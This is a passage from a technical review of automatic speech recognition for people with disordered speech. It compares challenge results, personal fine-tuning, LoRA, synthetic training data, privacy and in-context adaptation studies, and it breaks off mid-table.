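The Speech Accessibility Project's second challenge, part of the NeurIPS 2026 competition program (NeurIPS, 2026), corrects the imbalance between conditions. Its hidden test sets include 66 speakers with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 with stroke and only 13 with Parkinson's disease. The main measure is now character error rate, which the project chose because it agrees better with human judgments. A second track scores live transcription on both speed and accuracy.

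The prizes depend on the second of two hidden test sets, and the organizers had not released those results when one team published its account in November 2026. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, report a character error rate of 7.81% on the first hidden set, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. They fine-tuned a version of Parakeet with 1.1 billion weights on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 speakers. Their word error rate of 11.69% is higher than the winning 8.11% of 2025, but the two groups of speakers differ too much for the comparison to show whether recognizers have improved.

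Their live systems ran on ordinary processors, without a graphics card, and were almost as accurate, with an error rate of about 8%. The typical delays before the first stable word and after the end of speech added up to about 0.9 seconds.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured which speakers benefited. They grouped 124 speakers absent from the training data by how many errors Whisper made on their speech, rather than by clinical rating, and then compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. Using Whisper as the baseline would have biased the comparison, because some speakers fall in the worst group partly by chance and would look better on any second measurement. The table gives character error rates for sentences that did not occur in training.

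| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 37 | 2.38% | 1.91% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.57% | 4.04% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.00% | 10.89% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.88% | 30.62% | 41% |

The speakers whose speech is recognized least accurately gained the most, even in relative terms. In Google's experiment, the relative gain was about the same at every severity, but the two studies defined severity differently and counted different units. For the mildest group, the uncertainty ranges before and after fine-tuning overlap, so the gain may be smaller than it looks, or absent.

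The most severe group contains a fifth of the speakers, and the tuned model still gets almost a third of their characters wrong. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people can use a recognizer with error rates this high. They recommend that these systems support human communication partners rather than replace them.

Average scores were a poor guide for improving the model further. Several changes left the average score the same but made recognition worse for people who speak slowly or have severe impairments. Many apparent gains on a panel of 41 speakers were smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of speakers, and usually disappeared when the team tested the changes on other people.

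### Familiar sentences and familiar speakers

People who record for the Speech Accessibility Project often read the same prompts as one another. A test recording from a new speaker may therefore contain a sentence that the model has already met in training. To measure the effect, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model while holding back some recordings from 300 of the training speakers, and sorted the test recordings by whether the speaker and the sentence were familiar. These are the character error rates:

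| | Sentence in the training data | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker in the training data | 1.45% | 5.02% |
| New speaker | 2.58% | 6.42% |

After fine-tuning, Parakeet's error rate for new speakers was 2.5 times as high on new sentences as on familiar ones. The difference between new and familiar speakers was much smaller, with error rates of 6.42% and 5.02% on new sentences. Before fine-tuning, the familiar sentences were harder for Parakeet than the new ones, with error rates of 16.18% and 9.89% for the same new speakers. Fine-tuning removed 84% of these speakers' errors on familiar sentences and 35% on new ones.

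This is probably because a recognizer learns which words tend to follow one another as well as how they sound. After training on many examples of "turn on the kitchen lights," it may need only a few recognizable sounds to produce the whole sentence.

These figures show only an association, because the researchers did not randomly assign sentences or speakers to the groups. The four groups differ in speaker, prompt type and recording length. Familiar prompts are often short commands, and when the researchers compared recordings of similar length, the ratio fell from about 2.5 to 1.7. The effect of a familiar speaker is also uncertain, because the held-back recordings came from the same sessions as that person's training recordings. The model may have benefited from a familiar microphone or room as well as a familiar voice.

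Testing a model on sentences from its training data can make it look far more useful than it is. Across all recordings, most of which contained such sentences, the error rate of the most severe group fell from 56.44% to 16.38%. On new sentences alone, it fell only to 30.62%. The lower figure may be realistic for a user who controls a few household devices with fixed commands, since those commands could be in the training data, but someone who wants to dictate a letter should expect the higher one.

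The distinction also affects comparisons between shared and personal models. The lowest error rate in the study, 0.75%, was for held-back recordings of sentences that the same person also said in training. Tobin and colleagues kept all test phrases out of the shared model's training data but do not report doing so for the personal models. If the personal models trained on some of the test phrases, part of their lead came from familiar text, and the true gap is smaller than the reported one between the shared model's 17.5% error rate and the personal models' 11.3%.

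### Commercial recognizers

Most people with disordered speech depend on whatever recognizer their phone or computer provides. In Alsayegh and Masood's benchmark, all eight commercial systems had word error rates above 51% on severe dysarthria, so Whisper's poor performance on it was typical. Four of the eight were multimodal language models, which can use language patterns learned in training to guess unclear words, but by default they did no better on severe dysarthria than the conventional recognizers.

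Instructions helped some models a little. When Alsayegh and Masood told GPT-4o to transcribe word for word, its error rate on severe dysarthria fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages. Google's Gemini models switched less and did not consistently benefit. Describing the speaker's impairment to the model may not help much either. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested this with clinicians' ratings of features such as breathiness and imprecise consonants. One fine-tuned model, Voxtral-Small, did as well with wrong descriptions as with correct ones, and another gained only slightly from correct ones in two conditions.

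In Zoom's published comparison on the Speech Accessibility Project's data, its own recognizer had the lowest word error rate, at 5.72%. Microsoft's best system was second at 11.99%, and an OpenAI model was last at 21.68%. Zoom says it did not tune its model for the benchmark, but it was testing its own product, and rankings on this data depend partly on whether developers trained on the same prompts. Still, the wide spread suggests that the choice of recognizer matters a great deal for users with disordered speech.

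Newer versions of a shared recognizer are not always better for people with disordered speech. In the 2025 challenge, the unmodified Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 22.81% on the second test set, compared with 17.82% for its predecessor, large-v2. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine recent systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI on Dutch speech that included non-native accents and dysarthria, and found that companies' updates did not always improve accuracy or narrow the gaps between groups of speakers.

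Nearly all of the evidence on adding disordered speech comes from English. Some of the benefit may carry over to other languages, since Callyope, a French company that took part in the 2025 challenge, found that the project's English recordings also improved its recognition of patients in other languages. Testing this widely is difficult. *CANDOR* (2026), a multilingual collection of dysarthric speech, compares six languages other than English on synthetic speech because results from real speakers are too sparse. One of its sources of real Mandarin speech has 6,784 recordings but only three speakers, with a character error rate of 36.31%. There are no error rates for Tamil, Slovak, Akan, Ga, Luganda and Swahili because the underlying recognizer does not support them, although several have more dysarthric speech in the collection than some supported languages.

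## Training a speech recognizer for one person

To train a personal recognizer, the user first reads sentences aloud. The developer then chooses a starting model, decides which of its weights to tune, and tests the result on sentences not used in training. Corrections the user makes in everyday use can later be added to the training data.

Google's Project Euphonia tested personal models for 432 people with disordered speech, each of whom had recorded at least 300 short phrases (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021, *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*). The word error rate was 4.6%, compared with 31% for recognizers developed for typical speech. The personal models also made fewer errors than expert human transcribers, and the most severely affected speakers gained the most. However, short phrases are easier to recognize than conversation, and the median participant had recorded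 about two hours of speech.

### Three personal recognizers from 2026

Three research teams have since built recognizers for single speakers who don't use English, all starting from versions of Whisper.

| | German speaker | Portuguese speaker | Czech speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the speech disorder | Viral brain disease | Cerebral palsy | Spinal injury, with a permanent opening in the windpipe |
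| Speech recorded | 92 hours read aloud, 8.8 hours from everyday use | 3.4 hours read aloud | 37.8 hours, mostly scripted conversations |
| Starting model | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper Base |
| Method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Fine-tuning in four stages |
| Error before tuning | 128.4% of words | 30.4% of words | 111.8% of characters |
| Error after tuning | 9.7% of words | 12.4% of words | 50.6% of characters |

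The German speaker read fairy tales, and Huber and colleagues reserved the first 1.1 hours for testing. The error rate first fell to 15.8% with 1.4 hours of training speech, then to 10.7% with 22.5 hours and 9.7% with all the training speech. The speaker also used the model in a phone app that shows the transcript and can read it aloud, and corrected the model's mistakes there.

On these everyday recordings, the model trained on 1.4 hours got 38.0% of the words wrong, more than twice its error rate on fairy tales. The error rate fell to 16.1% with 22.5 hours and to 7.8% with all the read speech. The last figure may be too low because the reference transcripts began as the app's own output, so any mistake the speaker overlooked would count as correct.

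The Portuguese speaker, Paulo Condado, is a researcher who built the system for himself. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how he wrote and recorded 765 training and validation sentences in his office. His colleague Fernando Lobo, who had not seen those sentences, wrote 100 more for the test, and Condado recorded them on a different day. This is a stricter test than holding back part of the same recording session. The smaller Whisper medium also improved, from 49.2% to 17.0%.

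Condado's app turns his speech into text and then into a synthetic voice, which hides some of the remaining errors. If the recognizer writes "I scream" for "ice cream", a listener hears no difference. Recognition is noticeably worse in noisy places, which the test did not cover.

In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) studied speech recognition for a Czech-speaking teenager whose speech strangers cannot understand. They chose a version of Whisper small enough to respond within about 2.5 seconds on limited hardware. Its character error rate averaged 50.6% across scripted conversations, answers to questions and spontaneous talk.

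A recognizer with that error rate would be useless to most people, but human listeners also struggle to understand this speaker. The researchers played 25 isolated utterances of one to three words to human listeners. Eight strangers had an average character error rate of 118.2%, four of the speaker's assistants averaged 70.8%, and the recognizer had 56.5%. The best of the four assistants, a member of the research team who had prepared the recordings, had 42.3%. In real conversations, assistants can also read lips and ask questions, so the test understates how well they normally understand the speaker. The speaker reported that the system understands most things except the names of rockets and space shuttles.

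Studies like these can show that an approach works for someone. A fall in error rate from 128.4% to 15.8% is far too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences. The studies can also compare two methods fairly, since both are tested on the same voice. But they cannot show how many other people would get similar results, and people who complete dozens of recording sessions are probably unusually persistent. The final error rates also cannot be used to rank the three systems, because the languages, the test material and the severity of the disorders differ.

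### How much a person has to record

A larger study, *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (Tobin and Tomanek, 2021), gives a better idea of what a new user can expect. It trained models for 195 Euphonia participants on random samples of their recordings. A model counted as successful for home automation if its word error rate was at most 15%, the level at which Google Assistant carried out about 80% of home automation commands. The table gives the share of speakers whose model succeeded.

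| Severity | Speakers | No personal data | 50 phrases (about 4 minutes) | 250 phrases (18 minutes) | All recordings (median 2.1 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 69 | 45% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 62 | 10% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 49 | 10% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Most people with mild disorders needed only a few minutes of speech to reach the threshold. Almost a third of those with severe disorders did not reach it even with all their recordings. In conversation, only 52% of the severe group reached even a looser target of 20%.

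None of a speaker's test phrases appeared in that speaker's training data. If Google split the data the same way in its later comparison of shared and personal models, the personal models' better results were not due to having trained on the test phrases. Personal training also improved recognition of spontaneous speech, which 15 of the participants recorded separately. Training on 50 prompted phrases lowered their error rate by 34% on average, 250 phrases by 45%, and all their phrases by 56%.

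Recording takes longer than the speech itself, because the user also has to operate the recorder, read each prompt and rest. Tobin and Tomanek cite a report that Euphonia participants needed four to seven hours to record 1,500 phrases. At that rate, 250 phrases would take 40 to 70 minutes. Many people with speech disorders also have impaired movement, which slows every step.

More recent starting models still need data from the speaker. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, 2026) used parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which includes LoRA and similar methods, to adapt Whisper large-v3 to a Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke. His character error rate fell from 29.5% to 22.5% with five minutes of speech, 18.9% with ten and 14.2% with thirty. More than half of the improvement came after the first five minutes.

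Developers can make recording less tedious. The Czech speaker called reading sessions "a drag", so Nadrchal and colleagues replaced most of them with artificial conversations. A language model wrote dialogues about the speaker's interests and daily life. A synthetic voice played both parts, pausing for the speaker to repeat one character's lines. These sessions averaged 420 words, compared with 230 for reading.

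Another approach is to record only sentences containing words the recognizer got wrong. In *EvolveCaptions*, Wu and Jain (2026) paired each of 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers with a hearing partner, who corrected live captions of the speaker's words. A language model then wrote a short sentence around each corrected word for the speaker to record, and the system retrained a small Whisper model in under a minute. Over five rounds of reading, the median word error rate fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, and all 12 speakers improved.

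The speakers recorded only about five minutes of speech on average, but the hearing partners made about 72 corrections or uncertainty markings per session. Both groups found that their part took effort. Some speakers expected to make that effort for important meetings but not for casual conversation. Each pair had one session of about 90 minutes, so the study does not show whether people would continue.

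### Choosing a starting model and the weights to tune

A smaller or lesser-known model is sometimes the better starting point. In *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (TTS is text-to-speech), Mihajlik, Székely and colleagues (2025) had fine-tuned two recognizers on 21 minutes of speech from the same Hungarian speaker. A version of Whisper with 809 million weights reached a character error rate of 14.7%, while their own Hungarian recognizer, with 115 million weights, reached 8.9%. The Hungarian model already had a lower error rate on his speech before tuning, at 36% compared with 44%.

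Preparing a model for the speaker's language can also make it less accurate. Muller and colleagues first fine-tuned two general recognizers on other people's Hungarian speech. This lowered Whisper's error rate on the speaker from 32.2% to 29.5%, but raised that of Qwen3-ASR, a recognizer built around a language model, from 43.6% to 67.2%. They also tried LoRA on a multilingual version of Parakeet, and its error rate on the speaker rose from 50.6% to 69.1%. They did not adjust the training settings for Parakeet, so other settings might work. Still, a developer would do well to compare several starting models after tuning.

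Whisper's encoder converts audio into an internal representation, and its decoder generates text from that representation. Since dysarthria affects sounds rather than language, the encoder should need most of the change.

In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) tuned a small Whisper model separately for each of eight speakers with dysarthria. The untuned model had an average word error rate of 70.9%. Tuning only the decoder lowered it to 54.2%, while tuning only the encoder lowered it to 36.5%, the same as tuning both. For the Hungarian speaker, tuning the whole decoder gave a character error rate of 23.0%, about twice the 11.4% from tuning all the weights.

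With LoRA, adapting the decoder can still help. *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (Giaimis, Katkov and colleagues, 2026) used 22 minutes of speech from one Italian woman to test adapters in the encoder, the decoder or both, for four sizes of Whisper. Adapters in both parts gave the lowest error rate at every size. Adapters in the decoder alone made three of the four models slightly worse, while adapters in the encoder alone helped the two smallest models but made little difference to the larger ones. Adapting the decoder may therefore help only once the encoder has adapted to the voice.

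Model size mattered more than tuning for this speaker. The smallest Whisper had a word error rate of 68.8% before tuning and 53.8% after, whereas Whisper medium had 12.2% without tuning. Adapters lowered that to 10.4%.

### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA

For the German speaker, rank-8 LoRA produced between 15% and 39% more errors than full fine-tuning on the same amount of speech. Condado and Lobo were very satisfied with LoRA at the same rank, but they did not try full fine-tuning. They showed that LoRA can be good enough for one speaker, though full fine-tuning could still have been better.

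Muller and colleagues made the most informative comparison. They used the same Whisper model, the same 33 minutes of speech and the same test sentences for every method, and did three training runs with each.

| Weights tuned | Character error rate | Storage per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.46% | None |
| LoRA on attention layers | 13.86% | 63 MB |
| LoRA on attention and feed-forward layers | 12.09% | 115 MB |
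| All weights | 11.43% | 3,087 MB |

LoRA on the attention layers alone made 21% more errors than full fine-tuning, which is within the range that Huber and colleagues found. Extending it to the feed-forward layers, which hold many of the model's other large matrices, removed most of the difference. Much of LoRA's apparent weakness on this speaker therefore came from where the researchers had placed the adapters, as Thinking Machines found for language models. The remaining gap of 0.66 points is somewhat larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.50 points for full fine-tuning and 0.34 for the extended LoRA. The comparison may slightly favor full fine-tuning, because the researchers optimized the learning rate for that method but used a fixed one for LoRA.

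How unusual the speech is probably matters too. *UAF* (2026), which describes a system for spoken conversation with a language model, reports error rates of 0.80% for full fine-tuning and 0.84% for LoRA on a standard test of typical Chinese speech. An adapter has little left to learn when the starting model already recognizes the speech almost perfectly.

In the direct comparisons, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA with 33 minutes of Hungarian speech, when tested on sentences absent from training, and with 1.4 hours of German. These results do not support one reason Condado and Lobo gave for preferring LoRA, which was that they expected full fine-tuning to overfit when only a few hours of speech are available. In practice, LoRA uses less memory during training and produces much smaller files. It saved little time for the Hungarian speaker, taking 6.7 minutes compared with 7.6 for full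 fine-tuning.

Someone who needs one recognizer can easily store three gigabytes, so full fine-tuning is a sensible choice if the computer has enough memory. A company with 100,000 users would need about 309 terabytes for full copies of the model, but only 11.5 terabytes for the larger adapters. Muller and colleagues also tested three LoRA variants that take even less space, but these left the error rate within about one point of the untuned model's, probably because there was only enough data for about 80 training steps.

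### Tuning for the group, then for the person

A developer can also combine a group model with a personal one, by tuning first on other people with dysarthria and then on the user. Raja and colleagues compared this with the simpler strategies, using 132 minutes of English speech from eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. They reserved 97 prompts for testing and kept them out of every speaker's training data. These are the average word error rates when they tuned only the encoder:

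| Strategy | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Untuned Whisper | 70.94% |
| Group model, trained on other speakers | 49.30% |
| Personal model | 36.54% |
| Group, then personal: average | 36.53% |
| Group, then personal: best run for each speaker | 32.58% |

The combined strategy's average is practically the same as the personal model's. The 32.58% that Raja and colleagues emphasize uses only the lowest of seven results for each speaker. They had trained seven group models per speaker, each on a different six of the other seven people with the seventh held out for validation, and then tuned all seven to the speaker. The lowest of seven varying scores will usually beat a single score, even if the method is no better. A fair comparison would also take the lowest score from seven runs of the personal model, or choose among the combined models without looking at their test results.

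Needing fewer recordings from the user is a more credible benefit of group tuning. With group tuning first, 128 recordings gave an error rate of 36.43%, slightly better than the 36.99% from 256 recordings without group tuning. The advantage was larger with fewer recordings, as expected if group tuning mainly supplies what the model has not yet learned from the user's own data. The reduction in recordings would be smaller if the 36.43% also comes from the best runs, which is unclear from the description of the experiment.

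Some of what a model learns from one person with dysarthria carries over to others. For one speaker with severe dysarthria, untuned Whisper had an error rate of 99.5%. Models tuned to one of the other seven people averaged 76%, the group models averaged 65.4%, and the speaker's own model had an error rate of 43.3%.

A group model can also be a worse starting point than the untuned model. For the speaker with the clearest speech, the error rate was 7.1% without tuning and 6.6% with a personal model. It was 9.8% with the group models and still averaged 9.1% after further tuning to that speaker. When the researchers tuned the decoder along with the encoder at both stages, even the best runs of the combined strategy averaged 47.0%, compared with 36.6% for personal models tuned the same way.

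Earlier tuning stages can help most with speech that differs from the speaker's own training data, as the Czech project shows. Nadrchal and colleagues had no recordings of similar speakers, so they first tuned the model on typical Czech speech and then on a simulation of the speaker's condition. These stages made no difference to scripted conversations, which resembled the speaker's training data, but they cut the character error rate in spontaneous conversation from 94.9% to 63.7%. The intermediate models made more errors on this speaker than untuned Whisper, so a developer who judged each stage by its immediate results would have abandoned the approach.

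### When the user's speech changes

A personal model learns how someone spoke when they made the recordings, so it can soon be out of date if they have a progressive disease such as ALS. *An Analysis of Degenerating Speech Due to Progressive Dysarthria on ASR Performance* (Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues, 2022) followed four people with ALS, chosen because their speech had clearly deteriorated. One person's speech went from moderately impaired to almost absent in about six months.

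The researchers trained each personal model on 100 to 400 short phrases from the earliest stage and tested it on phrases from later stages. The personal models became less accurate as speech deteriorated, and so did the general and group models. The group model, trained on recordings of about 1,200 other people with speech disorders, eventually did slightly better than the outdated personal model for one person and nearly as well for another, without needing recordings from either.

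Two people had enough recordings to test remedies. Each training set had the same number of phrases, and only the recording dates differed. The table shows how many fewer errors per 100 words each remedy produced at the most severe stage, compared with training only on the earliest recordings. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Training phrases | Person 1 (400 phrases) | Person 2 (100 phrases) |
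|---|---|---|
| Half recent, with the old half discarded | 7 to 25 | 9 to 13 |
| Half old, half recent | 14 to 32 | 10 to 15 |
| All recent | 20 to 39 | 16 to 20 |

For the second person, 50 recent phrases worked better than 100 old ones. Keeping the old recordings alongside the new ones did no harm and probably helped. Tomanek and colleagues write that this advantage was statistically significant for the second person but not the first, but their confidence intervals indicate the reverse.

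The researchers conclude that people with ALS need not make many recordings early on if the only purpose is to improve recognition later. However, users then have to record again when speaking has become hardest. Corrections from everyday use could spread out this work, and a group model is a reasonable fallback for anyone who can no longer record. The study included only four people, chosen for their decline, so its results do not establish how often a typical user would need to retrain the recognizer.

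### Synthetic speech as a substitute for recordings

If a computer could imitate the user's speech, the user would have less to record. Mihajlik and colleagues had an unusual advantage in trying this because the Hungarian speaker, a university teacher, had recorded 13 hours of lectures before his stroke. They trained a speech synthesizer on about two hours of these lectures and then on 195 sentences he had read since the stroke. They varied the second training step to produce seven 10- to 12-hour sets of synthetic recordings with different degrees of impairment.

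Adding the two most useful sets to his 21 minutes of real speech lowered the character error rate from 8.9% to 7.3%, a relative reduction of 18%. But four of the seven sets made recognition worse when added individually, and the researchers chose the best combination by its score on the final test. Choosing by the separate validation recordings would have given a different set and an error rate of 7.8%. Leaving out the real dysarthric speech always made the results worse.

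Adding two hours of his fluent speech from the lectures did not help either, and the error rate rose to 10.7%. The recognizer evidently needed examples of how he now articulates words, rather than more recordings of his voice.

Most people do not have hours of earlier recordings, but newer synthesizers can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, gave one such system a sentence of about seven seconds from each of eight speakers with dysarthria. They generated 15 hours of training speech with the system and used it to tune one shared Whisper model for all eight.

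| Training data | Word error rate on real speech |
|---|---|
| None | 31.62% |
| Synthetic only | 26.00% |
| Real and synthetic | 25.12% |
| Real only | 24.44% |

The cloned voices thus provided 78% of the improvement from real recordings, using about a minute of speech in total from the eight people. Results varied widely between speakers, however. For three speakers with moderate to severe dysarthria, the mixture of real and synthetic speech worked best. For one speaker with moderate dysarthria, training on synthetic speech raised the error rate from 23.8% to 33.3%. The overall error rate also rose, to 28.4%, when the amount of synthetic speech was increased to 50 hours. The model may have begun to learn the synthesizer's flaws.

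The size of the benefit is uncertain because the experiment had only eight speakers. The researchers also tuned a single model for everyone, so the experiment does not show how well cloned speech would work for a personal model. The same kind of cloning might not work for very unusual voices. Nadrchal and colleagues tried several neural voice-conversion systems for the Czech speaker, but none reproduced the speech adequately. They instead slowed typical speech to a quarter of its speed, replaced the tone of the voice with noise and inserted pauses. This simulation lowered the average character error rate from 53.3% to 50.6%, so it saved the speaker little recording work.

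### Keeping the recordings private

Recordings of disordered speech can reveal a medical condition as well as a person's identity. Condado and Lobo point out that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation puts health data and voice recordings processed to identify the speaker in a special category with stricter rules. Voice cloning is another risk, since a few seconds of a recording can be enough to imitate the person.

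Training on the user's device avoids sending the recordings to a company. In *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech*, Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues (2021) tested this with 100 people who each supplied 50 short utterances. The median reduction in word error rate was 71%. On a home automation platform, the median task success rate was 81% with personalization and 40% without it.

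Today's larger recognizers are harder to run on a phone. The German speaker's app sends audio to a cloud server because a phone would be too slow. Condado's app sends it over an encrypted connection to his own desktop computer, which has 64 gigabytes of memory and also did the training. A reply takes 1.85 seconds on average over a local network. He and Lobo have published their code and instructions, but Condado is an experienced programmer, and they acknowledge that they have not yet shown that people without his expertise can repeat the process.

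Privacy also limits what other researchers can check or reuse. The Czech speaker and their legal guardian agreed to let the team publish 33 hours of recordings with personally identifiable information removed. The agreement covering the Hungarian speaker's recordings forbids redistribution, so others will be able to run Muller and colleagues' training code on new speakers but cannot repeat the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning on his speech.

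## Adapting to a speaker from a few examples, without retraining

A recognizer can also adapt to a person without any change to its weights. The user reads a few sentences once, and the developer stores the recordings with their transcripts. Whenever the user speaks, the model receives these examples before the new recording and transcribes only the new one. In this form of in-context adaptation, the examples can show the model how the user pronounces particular sounds.

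### What existing recognizers can do

Some recognizers can use such examples without any special training. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2026) tested six recognizers, including Whisper, on English sentences read by non-native speakers in *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition*. They joined the example recordings and the new recording into one, and supplied the examples' transcripts as if the recognizer had already written them. The recognizer then transcribed the rest. With four randomly chosen examples from the same speaker, Whisper's word error rate fell from 7.8% to 6.7%.

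Examples that shared words with the new sentence lowered the error rate to 5.1%, but finding them required the sentence's correct transcript. Searching with the recognizer's first attempt at the transcript instead gave an error rate of 6.0%. *TICL+* (2025) uses a similar search for children's speech.

Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, gave Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal up to twelve examples, about 50 seconds of speech. Errors fell by 19.7% on average. For one native speaker of Spanish, an extreme outlier, twelve examples lowered the error rate from 63.9% to 41.0%, but the transcripts were still poor. For one group of non-native speakers, a single example raised the average error rate from 6.5% to 10.5%. The researchers suspect that the model first had to adapt to the unfamiliar prompt format.

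### Training a model to use examples

Meta-learning trains a model on many small adaptation problems so that it learns how to adapt. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, training the language-model layers and leaving the part that converts audio into tokens unchanged.

Each training problem contained ten transcribed recordings from one speaker and an eleventh recording to transcribe. Only errors on the eleventh affected the model's weights. The speaker changed from one problem to the next, so the model could not succeed by learning a single voice, and training favored using the ten examples. The researchers mixed these problems with ordinary ones without examples.

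The table shows word error rates on the full Euphonia test, which has 5,684 recordings from speakers who were not in the training data.

| Training on disordered speech | No examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 19 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 31.7% | 29.1% | 26.8% |
| Only without examples (200,000 problems) | 17.1% | 16.0% | 19.1% | 12.6% |
| Only with ten examples (20,000 problems) | 24.4% | 11.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% |
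| Both kinds (20,000 of each) | 17.1% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Both kinds, with Speech Accessibility Project data added | 16.3% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 9.5% |

A model trained only without examples used them erratically, and its error rate rose when the number of examples went from five to ten. A model trained only with examples used them well, but it had never had to transcribe an unfamiliar voice without them, and its error rate when given none was 24.4%.

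The mixture largely avoided both weaknesses. Without examples, it matched the model trained on ten times as many ordinary problems, so a new user would get reasonable transcripts before recording anything. With five examples, it did somewhat worse than the model trained only with examples, but adding the second dataset removed that disadvantage. The model was trained with ten examples but also benefited when given nineteen.

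The model quickly learned to use examples. After 1,000 training problems, ten examples reduced its errors by 35%, compared with 19% before training and 39% after 50,000 problems. Its error rate without examples improved more slowly and leveled off after about 20,000 problems. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that learning to adapt to a speaker takes less data than learning disordered speech in general. That would make the method attractive where recordings are scarce. Other researchers have tried it on languages absent from a recognizer's training data.

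### Evidence that the model adapts to the speaker

The model evidently applies information from the examples to the new recording, rather than only learning what kind of task to expect. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by giving the final model five examples from other speakers. Its error rate on the full test rose from 16.3% without examples to 18.8%, whereas five examples from the right speaker lowered it to 11.3%. If the examples had only clarified the task, they would have helped no matter who was speaking.

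The reported 40% reduction in errors is relative to using the wrong examples. The reduction is 31% when compared with using no examples. The control does not separate the effect of the voice from the effects of the microphone and room, which are often the same across a speaker's recordings.

Examples from other people are not always harmful. Roll and colleagues found that Phi-4 Multimodal did better with a speaker's own examples than with those of another person with the same accent when given four to six examples, but not when given seven or more. People with the same accent share many pronunciations. Agarwal and colleagues drew their wrong-speaker examples at random from people with many different disorders, so they did not test whether someone with similar speech could supply useful ones. On a shared device, though, using another person's examples by mistake could be worse than using none.

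Agarwal and colleagues also tried choosing better examples in advance. Five recordings selected for varied content gave an error rate of 11.0%, and the five hardest for the model gave 11.4%, so neither method clearly beat random selection. Choosing the examples with the most similar text to each new sentence lowered the error rate to 9.9%, almost as low as with nineteen random examples. This search used the correct transcript of the new sentence, so the result shows only what a better search might achieve. Part of the gain may also come from familiar words rather than the voice. In practice, the search could use a first attempt at the transcript, but this would probably work worst for speakers with severe speech impairments, whose first transcripts contain the most errors.

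### Comparison with personal models

Agarwal and colleagues compared their model with earlier systems on a subset of the Euphonia test. With nineteen examples, its error rate was 13.9%, compared with 17.5% for the shared recognizer of Tobin and colleagues and 11.3% for personal models. The subset is harder than the full test, where the same model's error rate was 9.5%. With five examples, the model had an error rate of 11.3% on the full test, but this does not mean that it equaled the personal models, which had the same error rate on the harder subset.

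Even on the subset, the comparison is approximate. Agarwal and colleagues report 1,740 recordings and Tobin and colleagues report 1,134, so they may not have used exactly the same ones. The personal models also used an older, smaller recognizer, so a personal version of Gemini might have had a larger lead, but the researchers did not train one.

The results by severity appear to come from the full test, because they average out to roughly 9.5%.

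| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared recognizer, no examples | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% |
| Gemini, nineteen examples | 4.2% | 11.2% | 26.7% |
| Errors removed | 42% | 43% | 15% |

Severe speakers gained the least, and more than a quarter of their words were still recognized incorrectly. The two systems differ in both their underlying model and their use of examples, so the table does not show how much the examples helped at each level of severity.

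On the first test set of the 2025 Speech Accessibility Project challenge, Gemini had an error rate of 7.5% without examples and 5.3% with ten. The winning team's error rate was 5.97%, but its system had no transcribed recordings of the test speakers. On the second test set, Gemini's error rate with ten examples was 9.5%, higher than the winning team's 8.11%.

### Generating an adapter from one recording

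A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is a set of weights for another network. Müller-Eberstein, Yee and colleagues (2024), in *Hypernetworks for Personalizing ASR to Atypical Speech*, used one to produce a new LoRA adapter for every recording. The work, done mostly at Apple, requires no transcribed examples from the user. It has three steps:

1. Whisper's encoder processes the new recording, and the system averages the result over time into a single list of numbers.
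2. The hypernetwork takes this list, together with a code for a location in Whisper's decoder, and produces the matrices A and B of a rank-2 adapter for that location. It repeats this for each of the decoder's layers.
3. Whisper transcribes the recording with these adapters in place.

During training, transcription errors change only the hypernetwork's weights. As in ordinary LoRA, B starts as all zeros.

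The study used recordings from 237 people who stutter, have Parkinson's disease, or have dysarthria, in most cases caused by cerebral palsy. It tested on speakers held out of training and reported medians because repetition loops would have distorted the averages.

| Method | Median WER, all test speakers | Median WER, severe dysarthria |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Whisper | 16.2% | 100.0% |
| One LoRA adapter for everyone | 5.5% | 83.3% |
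| One LoRA adapter per dataset | 4.4% | 50.0% |
| Hypernetwork | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, one model for everyone | 2.1% | 0.0% |

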